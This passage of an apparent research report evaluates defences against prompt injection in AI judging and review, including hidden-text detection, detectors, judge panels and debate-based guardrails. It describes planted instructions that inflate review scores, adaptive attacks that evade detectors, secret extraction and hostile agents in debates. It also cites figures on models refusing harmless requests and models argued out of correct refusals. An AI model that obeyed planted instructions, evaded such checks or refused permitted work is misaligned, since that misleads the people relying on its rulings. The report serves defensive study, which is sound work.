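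Outright refusals are probably less common in newer models. Wuhrmann and colleagues consider refusal largely solved on their passages and want to build a harder set. Disclaimers may be more persistent, since Gemma 4, released in 2026, hardly ever refused but added more disclaimers than any other model tested. Model size is also a poor predictor, because Qwen3 32B produced no refusals or disclaimers while the larger Llama and Apertus models produced many.

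In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, GPT-5.5 classified the refusals, and its labels agreed moderately to highly with human ones on a sample of 100. This is somewhat encouraging about recent judges, but recognising a refusal is easier than ruling on a disputed case, and Claude's missing scores show that a commercial service can still withhold a judgment.

Better commercial models would not help every institution. Confidentiality rules can prevent a court from sending case files to an outside company, so it may only be able to use small models that run on its own machines.

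## Which defences have been tested, and do they hold?

A court or council that can only run a small model can still put defences around it. In the council's pipeline, these would apply to a submitted file in sequence. Software could first compare what a person sees on the page with what a model would read, and a second model could then look for planted instructions. The judge would read the file with a prompt designed to resist tampering, and other judges might vote on the same case. Finally, a person could check the ruling before the orchestrator sends it out.

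Most of these defences add time and model calls even when nobody is attacking, and some reject or garble honest submissions. A filter can stop attacks by blocking every document, so a defence's success rate means little without a measure of how often it rejects or garbles honest text.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Hidden text works because a person and a model read different versions of the same file. Software can expose it by comparing the text embedded in the file with the text that optical character recognition (OCR) reads from an image of each page. White letters on a white page appear only in the embedded text.

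In *ChatGPT*, a paper about AI-assisted peer review, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) combined this comparison with simple rules that look for instruction-like wording. In their test, the system correctly classified all ten altered manuscripts and all ten clean ones. That is encouraging, but ten clean manuscripts are too few to reveal much about false alarms. A checker that wrongly flagged a quarter of all clean papers would still clear ten in a row about 6% of the time.

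A similar tool, Murray's PhantomLint (2025), had a much larger trial. According to Gharami and colleagues, it ran on more than 3,000 documents, including every paper from ICML 2025, with very few false alarms. Its accuracy depends on OCR quality, and running it at scale can be expensive.

The council could go further and give the judge only the OCR text, which would keep out white text as the screenshots did in the test by Guo and colleagues. But this would introduce OCR errors, and one misread digit in a police table could matter more than most planted instructions.

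Both methods work only against hidden instructions. If the site's operator types the line in ordinary black letters on page 40 of an annex, the two versions of the page match, and a defence has to recognise the line by its meaning.

### Eight defences on one task

Li and colleagues compared eight defences on their translation task, in six language directions. Their figures imply that attacks succeeded in about 60% of cases without a defence. The first three defences in the table are detectors, and for these "normal judging kept" means the share of honest inputs they accepted. For the other five, it measures how well the defence preserved the judge's scores on clean inputs.

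| Defence | How it works | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Windowed perplexity filter | Applies that check to short stretches of text | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Simple model-based detector | Asks a model whether the input is safe | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenization | Breaks words into unusual pieces before the judge reads them | 16.8% | 29.7% |
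| Delimiters | Marks where the submission begins and ends | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Sandwich prompt | Repeats the judge's task after the submission | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Added instruction | Warns the judge about manipulation | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Adapted StruQ | Uses reserved markers to separate instructions from the submission | 59.8% | 84.1% |

Re-tokenization stopped the most attacks but ruined most ordinary judging. The simple detector had the best balance because it let through about as many attacks as the perplexity filter but accepted far more legitimate text. This is likely because the detector responds to what the text means, whereas the filter responds to how probable the wording is. The filter can therefore miss a fluent planted instruction and may reject a legitimate but clumsy translation into Yoruba.

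To rank the defences, Li and colleagues gave equal weight to the attacks that got through and the normal judging that was lost:

$$\text{combined risk} = \frac{\text{attacks that succeed} + \text{normal judging lost}}{2}$$

For the simple detector this is (27.33 + 33.33) / 2, or 30.33%, the lowest of the eight. An undefended judge loses none of its normal judging, so it scores (59.73 + 0) / 2, or 29.9%, which means that by this measure the best defence was no better than having none. The ranking identifies the least bad defence, but it doesn't give a council a reason to install one.

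Equal weights would also be wrong for a council that receives mostly honest files. If 10 of 1,000 submissions carried an attack, the detector would, at these rates, prevent about three successful attacks and wrongly block 330 honest submissions. Wrongful blocks would be more common in some language directions than in others, because the share of honest text accepted varied between directions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

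The detector needs one extra model call for each response it checks, while the five defences that change the prompt or the text need none.

### Finding the text and removing it

In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got better results from a detector in peer review. They used 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, with DeepSeek-Chat as the reviewer. Planted text that they had refined against a simulated reviewer raised the average rating from 7.06 to a perfect 10.00. Anyone who can submit a paper and practise on their own model could do the same.

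The first defence asked the reviewer to look for manipulation and then score the paper, in one step. The reviewer found the planted text in 99 of 100 papers, and the average rating fell to 7.27, which is statistically indistinguishable from the clean average. But individual ratings were still off in both directions, with 25 papers scoring more than 1.5 points above their own clean rating and 17 scoring more than 1.5 points below it. Detecting the attack seems to have made the reviewer score some papers too low without stopping it from scoring others too high.

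The researchers then split the work. One model call found the planted text and removed it, and another scored the cleaned paper.

| Version of the defence | Attacks detected | Average rating | Papers rated over 1.5 too high | Papers rated over 1.5 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and scoring in one step | 99% | 7.27 | 25 | 17 |
| Separate steps | 88% | 7.38 | 12 | 0 |
| Separate steps, with the detector also given the reviewer's role | 97% | 7.14 | 3 | 0 |

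The second version missed more attacks than the first but distorted fewer ratings, because a reviewer that is never shown the planted text can't be swayed by it or react against it. A council should therefore run detection separately from the judge, and measure how many rulings change instead of how many attacks the detector finds.

All 100 papers in these tests contained planted text, so the tests could not measure how often a detector flags clean papers. A detector that flagged every paper would have scored 100%.

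### When the attacker expects the detector

Zhou and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. They had a model write new planted text for each paper, with instructions to avoid the detector. Detection fell from 99 papers in 100 to 24. The average rating rose to 8.11, and 30 papers scored more than 1.5 points above their rating without planted text. Nine of the undetected papers received a perfect 10.

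A paper's author could mount this attack without access to the reviewing system. They would only need a model to write the text and knowledge that a detector was in use, which they would get from a council's published procedure.

The detector still helped: the adaptive text raised the average rating by 1.05 points, compared with 2.94 for the earlier text with no defence. Avoiding detection seems to have made the text less effective. But the researchers had not refined the adaptive text over several rounds, as they had the earlier text, and an attacker who did so might recover part of the difference. They also tested the adaptive attack only against the one-step defence, so it is unknown how well the better, two-step version would have worked.

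A drop like this is common. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to a summary by Gharami and colleagues, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, including some whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks. A defence's result against fixed attack text is best read as an upper limit on how well it will work once attackers know about it.

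Some detectors miss attacks that weren't designed to evade them. DataSentinel, for example, gives a model a test instruction along with the submitted text, and flags the text if the model stops following that instruction. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) explains that this method finds nothing when the text contains only a false claim, because the model keeps following the instruction. A forged police table would therefore pass. False claims don't always work, though. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Thornton in which planted comments saying that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

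### Changing the judge's prompt

Warnings, markers and repeated instructions add little overhead and don't harm honest parties, but they barely affected attacks in Li and colleagues' comparison. With three of the four prompt changes, the attack success rate was 1.4 to 4.1 percentage points higher than with no defence.

The fourth, an adaptation of a method called StruQ, may not provide its reported benefit of 6.5 points. The published figures imply that the attack success rate without a defence was 59.7% for each of the other seven defences but 66.3% for StruQ. Measured against 59.7%, StruQ's remaining success rate of 59.8% would be no improvement.

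Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* reports that it reduced attack success from over 50% to below 2%. This is a far better result than Li and colleagues found for the marking they tested, but the models and tasks differed, so the results do not show which kind of marking is better. Hines and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it. The council could reduce that risk by generating a new marker for every case.

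Rewriting the whole prompt has more support. Li and colleagues' redesigned template has the judge produce its own translation, compare both candidates with it, and write an explanation before choosing. Compared with the Arena-Hard template, it lowered Mistral-7B's average failure rate across three attacks from 61.67% to 17.50%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 15.42% to 3.61%. The researchers had tuned it against only one of those attacks, in one language direction, so the benefit carried over to other attacks and languages.

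It is unclear which part of the template helped. Arena-Hard also has the judge write its own answer and explain itself, so the gain must come from a smaller difference, such as the wording. Li and colleagues also did not test the template against someone who had read it. The council could borrow the idea by having its judge form a provisional view from the police figures before reading the advocates' arguments, but it would have to test the resulting prompt on its own model.

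### Training the judge to ignore planted instructions

A developer can train a model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. The original StruQ includes such training, but Li and colleagues tested only an adaptation without it. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, includes a trained defence called SecAlign++. The platform measures how often a model carries out the planted task and how well it still does the original one.

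Judging may be harder to protect from prompt injection than other tasks. If a model is summarising a report that contains an instruction to send an email, the instruction is plainly different from the task. But a judge is already supposed to produce a verdict, so a planted instruction to give a particular verdict is harder to distinguish from its real task.

Zhou and colleagues' undefended tests of GPT-5 hint at what training achieves. A blunt planted command raised the model's average rating by only 0.05 points, while text that told it what a reviewer like it should recommend raised the rating by 0.82. When a recommendation of this kind followed a blunt command, the rise was 0.20. GPT-5 apparently recognised the command and then resisted the recommendation too. But text disguised as reviewing guidelines raised the rating by 1.24.

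Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learned in training to resist undisguised commands in particular, though they inferred this from its answers and had no access to the training. If they are right, Claude Opus 4.5 may be less resistant to a well-disguised instruction than it was to the simple planted text in the Wharton grading study, which had almost no effect on it.

### Several different judges

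Maloyan tested filters and panels of judges against the automated search described earlier, which had succeeded in 73.8% of cases against Gemma-3-4B alone.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Content moderation | 67.5% |
| Filter for instructions | 63.7% |
| Perplexity check | 58.4% |
| All three filters together | 42.1% |
| Panel of 3 models | 39.4% |
| Panel of 5 models | 26.8% |
| Panel of 7 models | 19.3% |

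The margins of error are between five and seven percentage points, so three judges did about as well as three filters. Seven judges clearly did better, but every case then needed seven rulings. Panels also have an advantage over filters for honest parties, because they don't reject anyone's submission.

Voting alone cannot explain the improvement. If each of three judges falls for an attack with probability *q*, and they fail independently, the majority fails with probability

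$$3q^2 - 2q^3$$

With *q* at 0.738, the majority fails with probability 0.83, so three independent judges as weak as Gemma-3-4B would do worse than one. Maloyan makes the same point about the Condorcet jury theorem, which says that adding independent voters makes a majority vote more accurate only if each is right more than half the time. For a panel of three to fail in 39.4% of cases, each member would have to fail about 43% of the time, so the other models must have resisted much better than Gemma did.

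One possible reason is that text tuned to one model works less well on others. Maloyan reports that in preliminary experiments, panels drawn from one model family gained much less, which fits this explanation. If so, an attacker who tuned the text against the whole panel might undo much of the panel's gain. The judge models in the thesis are old, and its table of defences comes from an earlier publication.

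The lesson for the council is to choose judges from different developers and keep the weakest off the panel. A panel helps less against a misleading argument than against tuned text, because different models can all accept the same bad reasoning. Voting did little to help the model panels that Carro and colleagues tested.

### Excluding suspicious participants

In a multi-agent debate, the attack may come from a participant instead of a document. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each protected participant a small model that scores the other participants' messages. After every round, the model blocks the lowest-scoring participants for the rest of the debate. Feng and Pan trained it on more than 100,000 pairs of good and bad responses from debates they had attacked themselves.

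The defence was tested in groups of eight agents, three of them hostile, on six sets of questions. Without an attack, accuracy was 97% to 98%. By the third round, it recovered to between 90% and 94% under the three weaker attacks, and to between 83% and 88% under the three stronger ones. The scorer had not been trained on the three stronger attacks, so the difference may reflect unfamiliarity as much as strength.

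The paper's abstract reports a detection rate close to 100% within two rounds, but in the detailed results the scorer classified 85.9% to 92.1% of participants correctly. It missed 9% to 14% of the hostile ones and wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of the honest ones. If it flags each honest participant with a probability of 10%, independently, it will silence at least one in about 41% of debates with five honest participants. The scoring added only about 5% to the running time, so the main drawback is losing honest participants' contributions.

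The method removes honest participants even when nobody is hostile, because it removes the lowest scorers whatever their scores. If it removes one participant a round, a group of eight could lose up to three honest members in three rounds. Feng and Pan argue that adaptive attackers would struggle against the repeated scoring, but they did not test such attacks.

The method would be dangerous in judge-mediated debate. It was trained to recognise bad messages using questions with known answers, but one of the council's two advocates must always defend the answer that looks worse. Blocking that advocate would decide the case before the judge had heard both sides. Even in a multi-agent debate, the participant with the lowest score may be the only one that has detected the forged table.

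Using a stronger model may be a better defence than scoring the participants. In MADBench, collusion rarely succeeded when GPT-6 Astra filled every role, even without scoring.

### Fixed rules on the output

The defences so far depend on a model recognising an attack. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared that approach with fixed rules in ordinary program code in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Their automated attacker tried to extract secrets from a model's instructions, revising its methods over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attempts against nine defence setups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one with no leaks, in 15,000 attacks, was a filter that checked each response against fixed rules before the user saw it. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company whose tools the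 paper recommends, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

Fixed rules can fail too, because they protect only against the outputs their designers anticipated. Maloyan describes a 2024 contest in which attackers tried to extract secrets from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 behind three layers of defence: instructions, a filter written in code and a filtering model. The layers cut the attackers' success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%. Some of the successful attackers got the secret out in an altered form that the filters missed.

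This approach suits the council's actions better than its verdicts. A few lines of code can stop the orchestrator from opening files outside the case or emailing anyone except the parties, whatever the models conclude. Such rules cannot detect a corrupted ruling, because "the site did not raise crime" is a permitted answer whether or not the judge was manipulated.

### How many flagged submissions are guilty?

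Suppose 10,000 parties submit documents and 1% of them, or 100, have planted text. A detector catches 95% of the planted text and wrongly flags 2% of honest submissions, which sounds accurate. It flags 95 guilty submissions, and also 198 of the 9,900 honest ones:

$$\frac{95}{95 + 198} \approx 32\%$$

Two out of three submissions the detector flags are innocent, so if the council fined every flagged party, it would mostly punish honest ones.

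The result depends heavily on how common planted text is:

| Submissions with planted text | Guilty and flagged, per 10,000 | Honest and flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |

Like the STJ with its 40 filings, a council would not know which row applied to it. Adaptive attacks would make the detector's flags less reliable. If dishonest parties learned to avoid the detector and it caught only 24% of them, as in Zhou and colleagues' test, it would flag 24 guilty submissions and the same 198 honest ones. Only 11% of the flags would then be correct, and the most skilful cheats would be the most likely to escape.

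If 1% of submissions are guilty, a detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one honest submission in 2,000, for 95% of its flags to be correct. None of the detector tests above was large enough, or reported enough about clean documents, to establish a rate that low. PhantomLint's trial came closest because of the number of documents it covered.

A flag is therefore a reason to inspect the file but never enough for a penalty. When the text is hidden, inspection can confirm it quickly, as it did in Parauapebas, but the council then knows only that the text is there. The operator may have submitted the shopkeepers' survey without knowing what someone else had put in it, and could be as blameless as the client in the Parauapebas case.

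Automatic detection also becomes less worthwhile as judges improve. If a model ignores nearly all simple planted text, as the best ones did in the Wharton study, a detector prevents few wrong rulings but still flags just as many honest parties. The defence experiments described here used older or weaker judges, so they probably overstate what a detector would add to the strongest models of late 2026.

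### Honest text that looks like an attack

Some false alarms are predictable, because documents about planted instructions have to quote them. Examples include a party's accusation that its opponent planted an instruction, court rulings on the subject, law firms' alerts and research papers. Zhou and colleagues' detector looks for the phrases such instructions use, so it would probably flag their own paper, which prints several of them.

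In the council's case, this could reverse the intended effect. Suppose the residents' association finds the line in the shopkeeper survey and quotes it in full in a complaint. The detector blocks the complaint. If the operator disguised the original line well enough, or put it in an image the detector did not read, the judge receives the survey without the evidence of tampering.

The defences differ in how they treat such a complaint. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text doesn't flag it, because the quotation appears in both. That check can still raise false alarms over harmless invisible text or a table that the OCR has misread. A model-based detector is more likely to block the complaint, and a version that deletes suspicious passages would remove the accusation's central evidence while leaving a document that looks complete. Perplexity filters can block any unusual text,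 including code, tables and poor translations. Panels and prompt changes don't block any text, so the honest party's complaint reaches the judge, but the quoted instruction in it could still influence the judge.

Before using a detector, a council could test it on honest documents that discuss prompt injection, alongside ordinary files and altered ones. It should report the false-alarm rate for the first group separately, because such documents are rare and even a high error rate on them would hardly affect the overall figure. When the detector blocks something, the party should be told and have a way to object.

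### What a person can add

In the worked example, reviewers would have to examine 293 flagged files out of 10,000. A small staff could do this, and it would clear most of the 198 honest parties who were flagged. The review would not catch the five guilty submissions that the detector missed, or the 76 it would miss if the attackers had adapted. To estimate how many guilty submissions were missed, the council would also need to examine a random sample of the unflagged files.

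People and software miss different things. Software easily finds white text that a person cannot see on a normal page. But a person can notice odd gaps, as Judge Spader did, or ask why an annex about street lighting contains a sentence addressed to an AI model. The reviewer should therefore see both the page as it normally appears and the text the model received, with any hidden passages highlighted.

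The reviewer should read the main documents before the ruling, as should an arbitrator who signs a drafted award. This takes longer, and a council that adopted the system to save time would be tempted to skip the reading.

Human review is a weaker defence against open persuasion, which also swayed people in the detective-story debates. To resist such persuasion, the reviewer needs something to check the arguments against, such as the patrol records that Advocate A left out.

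## Can a debate among models serve as the guardrail?

Several research groups have tried replacing a safety filter with a small debate about each text. One model argues that the text is harmful, another argues that it is acceptable, and a judge classifies it. If the text were the council's academic evaluation, the first model would quote the passage on injecting heroin, and the second would reply that the passage describes a health service and doesn't teach anyone to make drugs.

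A debate might reduce over-refusal because one model is assigned to defend legitimate content, whereas a single model asked whether a text is dangerous may look only for danger. But the defender has its own guardrails. If it refuses to defend the text or defends it weakly, as advocates sometimes do on sensitive claims, the judge receives mainly the case for blocking it. A debate also needs at least three model calls per text, while a filter needs one.

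### AutoDefense, an early form

*AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has several models split the work of checking a model's answer, but none of them has to defend it. The first works out the intention behind the answer, the second guesses what request could have produced it, and the third decides whether the user may see it.

The researchers used a jailbreak to put 390 harmful questions to GPT-3.5, five times each. The attack succeeded in 55.74% of cases without the defence and in 7.95% when the small model LLaMA-2-13B filled all three of the defence's roles. The defence wrongly blocked 6.76% of answers to everyday requests. These requests were mostly innocuous, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the defence would block legitimate text on sensitive subjects.

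Most of the protection came from the steps themselves. When LLaMA-2-13B carried out all of them in a single call, it let through 9.44% of attacks and blocked 9.24% of harmless answers. Zeng and colleagues made the same comparison with nine models. Using three roles reduced wrongful blocks for seven models but let more attacks through for five, and only two improved on both measures. Mistral 7B became more lenient, with wrongful blocks falling from 3.98% to 0.60% and successful attacks rising from 12.31% to 22.82%. LLaMA-2-7B became stricter and blocked 37.32% of harmless answers instead of 17.16%.

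### CourtGuard (2025), which looks for planted instructions

Two unrelated systems are called CourtGuard. The first, *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025), detects prompt injections using models small enough to run on a local computer. A "prosecution attorney" argues that the input is a prompt injection, a "defense attorney" argues that it is benign, and a judge decides between them. The baseline is a single call to the same model.

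The researchers tested both on 5,000 emails from a prompt injection contest and on 330 harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks.

| Model | Attack emails caught by single judge | Attack emails caught by CourtGuard | Harmless prompts flagged by single judge | Harmless prompts flagged by CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.68% | 73.81% | 41.52% | 26.36% |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 59.82% | 14.88% | 9.39% | 5.45% |
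| Phi-4-mini | 17.42% | 25.63% | 0.91% | 0.91% |

The debate cut false alarms for two of the three models, but those two also missed far more attacks. With Llama, CourtGuard wrongly flagged 13 fewer of the 330 harmless prompts but let through 85% of the attack emails.

A detector can always reduce false alarms by flagging less, so the debate should at least do better than ignoring some of the single judge's flags at random. A third dataset, from the company Qualifire, mixes jailbreaks with harmless prompts and allows this check. With Gemma, the single judge caught 98.59% of the jailbreaks and flagged 58.14% of the harmless prompts, while CourtGuard caught 64.68% and flagged 51.52%. Randomly ignoring about one in nine of the single judge's flags would have brought its false alarms down to CourtGuard's level, and it would still have caught

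$$98.59\% \times \frac{51.52}{58.14} \approx 87\%$$

of the jailbreaks. The debate also did worse than random discarding with Llama, and slightly better with Phi. Another results table in the paper gives 83.10% instead of 64.68% for Gemma's CourtGuard, which would still be below 87%, but the lower figure is the one that fits the reported overall accuracy.

Wu and Maslowski noticed that the single judge often seemed to assume an answer before giving any reasons, whereas CourtGuard's judge almost always discussed both possibilities. They suggest, without having tested it, that the quick answer draws on what the model learned about prompt injections in training, and that making the model weigh two arguments interferes with this.

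A specialised classifier may suit the task better than either. Qualifire reports that its own small detector, Sentinel, scores 97.6% on this dataset and takes about 0.02 seconds per input. CourtGuard scored between 54.96% and 70.96%, and a language model running locally can take several seconds.

### CourtGuard (2026), which argues from written policies

The second system checks whether a model's response is harmful. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, store policy documents in a searchable collection and retrieve the passages most similar to the response. An "attacker" uses them to argue that the response breaks the rules or could cause real harm, and a "defender" answers with exemptions, such as research or education. After two rounds, the judge gives one score for the breach of policy and another for the practical threat, each from 1 to 3:

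$$\text{total} = \text{policy score} + \text{practical score}$$

A total of 2 or 3 is safe, 4 is borderline, and 5 or 6 is unsafe. If the judge gave the passage about injecting scores of 2 for policy and 1 for practical threat, the total would be 3 and the passage would stay in the file.

The researchers compared the system with 17 other guards on seven public datasets and a small one of their own. One of the public datasets, XSTest, includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to test for over-refusal.

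| Guard | Average accuracy on eight datasets | Accuracy on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4, a trained classifier | 77% | 94% |
| WildGuard, a trained classifier | 86% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with a plain prompt | 83% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with a reasoning prompt | 85% | 91% |
| Several GPT-OSS-20B models voting | 86% | 89% |
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B, one round | 86% | 94% |
| CourtGuard with GPT-OSS-20B, two rounds | 87% | 97% |

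CourtGuard had the highest average, but only by about a point. On XSTest, it beat the reasoning prompt and the voting panel, and the second round helped, as one would expect if the defender's replies matter. The plain prompt did just as well on XSTest with one model call, but it missed more harmful responses on other datasets.

Accuracy combines missed harm with false alarms. The two rates are available separately for another set of responses, which three people labelled by hand. With GPT-OSS-20B and two rounds of debate, CourtGuard caught 95.7% of the harmful responses and flagged 11.5% of the harmless ones. The plain prompt did worse on both, catching 67.8% and flagging 22.8%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a single model trained to apply a written policy, caught less harm than CourtGuard (90.1%) but raised fewer false alarms (6.9%). Switching the debate to Llama-3-70B lowered CourtGuard's rates to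 87.8% and 5.7%.

Better documents seem to account for much of the benefit, so it is hard to say how much comes from the debate itself. Suleymanov and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B scored 81.7% on the JailJudge dataset without retrieved policies, 84.0% when it debated using one organisation's policy, and 88.7% when they added a second policy. With Llama-3-70B, the debate with one policy scored slightly below the version without retrieval.

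An operator can change CourtGuard's rules by replacing its policy documents, without retraining. Given Wikipedia's vandalism policy, CourtGuard classified 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for the underlying model and 90 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. A council could load its own rules on evidence, including one that permits medical descriptions of drug use. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that a badly drafted or overly broad policy would lead to automated censorship.

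### Cheaper safety evaluation

Researchers also use debate to score how harmful a model's answers are after a jailbreak attempt. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) have a critic, a defender and a judge discuss five safety aspects chosen for each case. They tested the method on 11,100 human-labelled answers, covering 100 harmful goals, 12 ways of asking and 11 models.

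They measured agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If a judge agrees with people on 85% of cases and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. A kappa of zero means the agreement is no better than chance.

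| Judge | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.759 | $0.90 |
| Debate with Qwen3-14B | 0.733 | $0.41 |
| JailJudge, an earlier multi-agent method, with Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | $0.43 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B, a trained classifier | −0.006 | $0.01 |

The debate came close to GPT-4o for less than half the price, at mid-2025 rates. Debating raised kappa from 0.571 with no debate to 0.696 after one round and 0.733 after three, though it fell slightly to 0.722 after five. This is useful for a court that can only run small models.

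The comparison with GPT-4o may slightly understate the debate's performance. Lin and colleagues had people recheck an answer when the first human score, GPT-4o's score and a DeepSeek model's score were more than two points apart. If the first human scorer and both models made the same mistake, the answer was less likely to be rechecked, which would favour GPT-4o. The benchmark also starts entirely from harmful goals, so it doesn't test whether the debate would protect a legitimate document such as the academic evaluation.

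### RedDebate and the model that didn't grow safer

Debate can also make the debaters' own answers safer. In *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025), three models answer a harmful request, read one another's answers and revise over three rounds. A separate classifier, LlamaGuard, then labels every answer safe or unsafe.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, three small models gave unsafe answers 38.7% of the time when each answered once. The rate was 32.9% when each revised its own answers alone, 28.8% when they debated, and 21.0% when another model also asked them probing questions. By contrast, Qi and colleagues' debate systems gave more harmful answers than single models. The three small models may have done better because their debates encouraged them to examine safety.

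The benefit depended on whether the models could use criticism. Asad and colleagues replaced one debater, a Llama model tuned to follow instructions, with its untuned base version. The base model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 33.8% in the first round to 43.3% in the second, then fell only to 38.8% in the third. It largely ignored the other models' arguments and kept repeating unsafe content. A council that picked a small model only because it was cheap could end up with a debate in which the models don't respond to each other's arguments.

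Even tuned models sometimes became less safe. Llama and Phi often began with a short, cautious answer, then gave an unsafe one as they answered questions and elaborated. This happened most in a version with a "devil" that challenged every answer, including safe ones, so an assigned opponent can argue a model out of a correct refusal.

Stronger models improved more consistently. Between the first and third rounds, unsafe answers fell from 5.5% to 0.5% for Grok-4, from 28.3% to 2.5% for the full-size DeepSeek-R1, and from 9.0% to 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No run tested these three models revising their answers alone, so some of the improvement could come from having a second and third attempt rather than from the debate.

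The system can also store lessons from past failures. One form of memory turns these lessons into fixed rules that block similar requests, which cut the small models' unsafe answers to 3.6% with little sign of extra refusals. A different combination of memories reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that Mistral answered from 73.6% to 59.6%.

All these safety figures depend on LlamaGuard's labels. LlamaGuard agreed with people on 87% of the 315 answers that Asad and colleagues checked, but Lin and colleagues found that LlamaGuard3-8B did no better than chance on their own benchmark.

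### The guard reads the same hostile text

The main objection to all these designs is that the guard has to read the text it is guarding against. If the shopkeeper survey contains a planted instruction, the prosecutor, the defender and the judge could all follow it. The defender also gives the attacker some help, because its job is to find the best case for the text, and it will develop any plausible cover story in the text into an argument.

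The reply is that the prosecutor has a reason to point out the planted line, and a judge who has been warned may resist it. Whether this makes the guard safer depends on how often the line silences the prosecutor:

$$\text{debate fails} = (1-p)\,a + p\,b$$

Here *p* is the chance that the line silences the prosecutor, *a* is how often the judge is fooled when the prosecutor speaks up, and *b* is how often it is fooled when the prosecutor doesn't. Suppose a single judge is fooled 30% of the time, *a* is 10% and *b* is 60%. The debate is safer than the single judge only if the line silences the prosecutor less than 40% of the time. When the same model plays every role, a line that silences the prosecutor is also likely to fool the judge, which makes *b* higher.

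No one has measured these quantities for the systems described here. None of the five papers reports, in its main experiments, an attack designed to mislead the guard:

- Wu and Maslowski came closest, because their guard read real planted instructions. But contestants had written those for an email system, and the paper says that it did not test adaptive or multi-turn attacks. The missed emails could mean that the judge obeyed them, that the defender won the argument, or that the judge was reluctant to flag anything.
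- Suleymanov and colleagues included 50 responses from an "adaptive" attack, but it was adapted to the model that wrote the responses. The guard also retrieves whichever policy passages most resemble the response, so an attacker might influence which rules the debaters see.
- Lin and colleagues scored answers produced by jailbreaks aimed at other models.
- Zeng and colleagues recognised the danger and kept the user's prompt away from the guard, since it might trick the guard too. This works when the guard is checking a model's answer. The council would be checking the submitted document itself, so it would have nothing to withhold.
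- Asad and colleagues exposed their debaters to existing jailbreak prompts, and debate with memory usually beat self-criticism. They name poisoning of the stored lessons as a risk but did not test it.

*BARRED* (2026) uses debate before the guardrail is built, to help produce training data for guardrails that enforce a custom policy. One model tries to catch every violation, the other applies the criterion strictly, and they reconsider when they disagree. A party to a live case could not plant text in that debate, but the finished guardrail would still have to read the party's documents.

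A debate used as a guardrail only has to return a label, so the council can run it without the tools that made unauthorised actions possible in other debates. An attacker who makes it return the wrong label can at most get a malicious document admitted to the case or a legitimate one rejected.

The council could save compute by debating only the documents that a lighter filter has flagged. The defender could then clear the academic evaluation, and the debate could not add any false alarms. But a hostile document that the filter had caught would also get a second chance to get through. Before relying on this setup, the council would need to test it with planted text written to win the debate, and count how often the prosecutor dropped its case.
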